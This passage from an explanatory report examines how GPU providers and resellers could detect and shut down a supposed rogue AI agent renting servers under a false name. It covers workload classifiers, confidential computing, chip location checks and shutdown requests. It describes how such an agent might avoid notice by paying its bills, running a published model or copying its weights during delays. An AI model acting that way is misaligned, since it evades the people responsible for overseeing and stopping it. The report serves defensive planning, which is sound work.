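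One classifier uses readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of one GPU (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026).

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine readings from the GPU itself, once a second | Current in the power cables, 10 million times a second |
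| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time | One H200 |
| Test jobs | 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, including 36 of mining | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs |
| Question for the classifier | Is this GPU training a model? | Is this training, inference or something else? |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

The 98.2% figure applies only to the yes-or-no question about training. Rahman and Tajdari also confirm earlier findings that classifiers can distinguish AI work from cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering.

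Even these low error rates would produce many false alarms in a data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly detected training in about 3% of cases where there was none. It classifies 30 seconds at a time, so at that rate a server that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A provider could reduce that number by averaging over many readings or requiring more certainty before raising an alarm. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

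The models in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests had 4 to 21 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a trillion-parameter model spread over eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari did include very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3. Both teams also disguised some training jobs, which made detection less reliable, sometimes much less. Detection mostly recovered after the teams trained their classifiers on similar examples.

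Bare-metal rental is a more basic problem because the customer controls the operating system as well as its own programs, so the provider would be relying on readings from the customer's own software. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the operating system, but they conclude that whenever the monitored party controls the machine, the readings need protection in the hardware itself.

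An external sensor avoids this problem, but someone has to install one on each machine. That would be easier for a neocloud than for an outside inspector, because the neocloud's staff already work in the building. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements, so a cheaper sensor might be enough. It would still have to take about 39,000 measurements a second, probably far more than data centres normally record.

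*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that a chip vendor can no longer see how a GPU is used once the GPU joins a distributed network. The study looked for a way to detect use without trusting the machine or the GPU. It tested whether small computing tasks and memory checks respond measurably when a GPU is also running something else, such as a language model. Such tests could help a pooled network find out whether a distant GPU is busy, but not who is using it or why.

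### Whose model is running?

A rogue agent on a rented server mainly does inference, and so do many ordinary customers. A neocloud might have 1,000 rented servers, with 600 running inference, one of them for a rogue agent. A classifier that identified inference perfectly would cut the number of suspect servers from 1,000 to 600.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what they are running and compare the declaration with the classifier's output. This could catch a company that secretly trains a model. But an agent could truthfully declare that it was running a published model for inference, and the classifier's output would match.

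With enough effort, a provider might be able to tell that a server was running a particular model, such as Kimi K3. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that distinguishes families of inference jobs with 87–93% accuracy, but its measurements make the job take 13 to 54 times as long. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals to recover a neural network's architecture, and even its weights.

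Identifying the model a customer is running would help most if the agent's weights were stolen. An unpublished model should not be running on a stranger's server, so recognising it there would be enough to identify the agent. But the developer would first have to tell GPU sellers what to look for, and it might not want to describe the architecture of its best model to hundreds of companies. Identification helps much less if the agent runs on a published model. If 50 of the neocloud's 600 inference customers run that model, identifying it only narrows the search to those 50.

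A provider can't tell by measuring the chip whether someone authorised a job. The GPU performs the same calculations whether the instructions come from an employee, an agent working for a company, or an agent that nobody is responsible for. To find out, the provider has to reach a person who can take responsibility for the account, which depends on whether it checked the customer's identity at sign-up.

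### What usually gives an intruder away

In the best-documented cases of stolen computing, somebody was losing money. Charles Parks opened numerous accounts with two cloud providers between January and August 2021 and used more than $3.5 million worth of computing without paying, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He told one provider that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students, but he was mining cryptocurrency. A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison in August 2025.

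Both providers had believed him enough to grant him extra computing power. They later asked about his unpaid balances and odd data usage, and he put them off. It is hard to say how much attention the usage would have received if he had not also owed them a lot of money.

Parks mined less than $1 million worth of cryptocurrency with that $3.5 million of computing. At those prices the scheme was profitable only if he didn't pay, and the unpaid bills were bound to expose it eventually. An agent that earns more than its rent can pay its bills and avoid being exposed this way.

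Other miners take over machines that a legitimate customer is paying for. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes several incidents in which attackers installed mining software within about 48 hours after a flaw in a popular web framework was disclosed. The customer can notice that the machine has slowed down or that the bill has jumped, and has good reason to complain.

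People who steal AI access depend on the same kind of victim. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that attackers had used stolen cloud credentials to reach ten AI model services and intended to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid. That September, Sysdig found that the buyers included people banned by AI companies and entities in sanctioned countries. A later Sysdig post describes resale through an underground marketplace. This partly hides the buyers, because the AI company sees only the name of the customer whose credentials were stolen, but it lasts only until that customer reads the bill.

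A tenant who pays on time leaves no unpaid balance and no victim with an unexpected bill, so the seller must rely on weaker signs, such as a card that fails or an account holder nobody can reach by phone. The seller also has a reason to keep a customer who pays on time.

Quiet intruders can remain in a system for a long time even when there is a victim. Google Cloud's report describes one espionage case in which attackers kept access to an organisation's systems for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of data, and another in which a group went undetected for at least 18 months. These attackers hid inside large corporate networks rather than renting servers. If anything, a tenant can remain more easily, because providers expect to have tenants on their servers.

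### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to stop a provider from reading the memory of a customer's virtual machine. The processor keeps the customer's code and data encrypted or otherwise isolated while it works on them. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what is running inside the virtual machine, and the customer decides what to reveal and to whom.

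Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel already had this feature, and that providers were increasingly offering it to customers. They treat it as a tool that could help customers comply with future rules, since no regulation then required it. Methods for using it to prove facts about an AI job, such as which data a company had trained on, still needed work before ordinary data centres could rely on them.

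Confidential computing stops an upstream provider from looking inside a suspicious virtual machine. This loss is limited because providers already promise not to read customers' data unless they have permission, need to maintain the system or are legally required to. They also still have their billing, power and network records, and can switch the machine off. The loss would matter most after a court order, when an investigator with a legal right to the data might get only encrypted memory.

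A provider could also use attestation to screen customers, renting servers only to those who prove which model they are running and refusing any whose proof shows a model that its developer has never released. This would burden customers with private models, who would need some way to show that they own them. It would do little against an agent running a published model, because its attestation would be genuine.

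### Chip location checks

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia had described the tool as optional. Nvidia says it already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The new requirement is meant to verify the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

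Nvidia says a small program on each server sends readings to its cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most about 100 km away. The location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not two data centres in the same city.

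Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. The tool can monitor H100s, but according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, cryptographic attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It is also unclear who would keep the program running on a bare-metal server. For now, Nvidia will keep inspecting sites in person.

Location checks may also become law. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed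 the act in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said that Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had privately told him that tracking was feasible.

Location data does little to help an upstream provider find a rogue agent, because the provider already knows where its own building is. A chip doesn't move when a reseller rents it out, so an agent's server would pass every location check. These checks can catch smugglers, who do move chips. The other readings may be more useful, since they include power use and memory activity, much like the data in Rahman and Tajdari's study. Nvidia could therefore have the data to classify jobs at many neoclouds at once, though it would have the same difficulty telling one inference customer from another.

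The tool is purely observational, according to Tom's Hardware, so Nvidia could not use it to disable smuggled chips even if it found them in China. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Shutting down a rogue agent is therefore up to the companies that operate the servers.

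### A shutdown request in a chain of three companies

Suppose a neocloud rents 20 servers with eight GPUs each to a large reseller, which rents five of those servers to a small reseller. A rogue agent then rents one server from the small reseller under a false name. An AI developer or the police ask the neocloud to shut the agent down. The neocloud's options depend mostly on what the request contains.

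| The request contains | Who can find the server | What the neocloud can do alone | Other customers affected | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server's own internet address and an exact time | The neocloud | Switch off that server | None, unless the small reseller has divided the server among several users | Checking that the request is genuine |
| An address that several servers share | Whoever runs the shared connection | Cut off everything behind that address | Everyone behind the address | Waiting for traffic records |
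| The customer's name or payment details | The small reseller | Suspend all 20 servers | Users of up to 19 other servers | Passing the question through two companies |
| Only a description of the model | Nobody, in most cases | Nothing targeted | Possibly every customer running inference | Finding a way to identify the server |

In the easiest case, the neocloud looks up the address and turns the server off without anybody's help. If the small reseller rents out single GPUs, however, up to seven other users could lose their work. Cutting the server's network connection may be better than cutting its power. Either way the agent can no longer act through the server, but a server without power loses whatever was in its memory, including possible evidence of which model was running. (With confidential computing, that memory might be unreadable anyway.)

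The neocloud first has to decide whether to believe the request, since a competitor or a prankster could send a false one. Wrongly suspending one server would cost it only about $570 a day in rent at the late-November rate. Suspending the large reseller's whole reservation would cost about $11,300 a day in rent. Users would also lose work, and the neocloud might be sued. A careful neocloud will therefore act quickly on a request with an exact address and hesitate over anything broader.

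If the request gives only a name, the neocloud has to ask the large reseller, which has to ask the small one. The small reseller can then close the account itself. If each reseller takes one working day to respond, the agent keeps its server for two working days, and a request that arrives on a Friday evening may take until Tuesday. That is ample time for an agent to copy its weights. The small reseller might also ask its customer for an explanation first, as a company might with an ordinary complaint, which would warn the agent. It is safer to disconnect the server before asking questions.

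A request that describes only the model is hard to act on, because nobody knows which server is running it. The neocloud could list the servers with enough memory that seemed to be running inference, but most would belong to innocent customers. To go further, it would need the developer's help in recognising the model, or a court order.

Contracts could remove much of the delay. The neocloud could require each reseller to record which customer had which server and when, answer urgent requests within an hour at any time of day, and put the same duties on any company it rents to. A large reseller could probably afford someone on call at night. A two-person company might not, and could instead agree to let the neocloud disconnect a server without asking.

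Even an immediate shutdown can fail if the neocloud doesn't explain it. To a reseller, a server that suddenly goes offline looks like a hardware fault, and resellers normally respond to those by apologising and giving the customer another server. A reseller with automated purchasing might supply the replacement within minutes, perhaps from a different neocloud. The neocloud therefore has to tell the large reseller at once why it disconnected the server, and the large reseller has to tell the small one before anyone replaces it.
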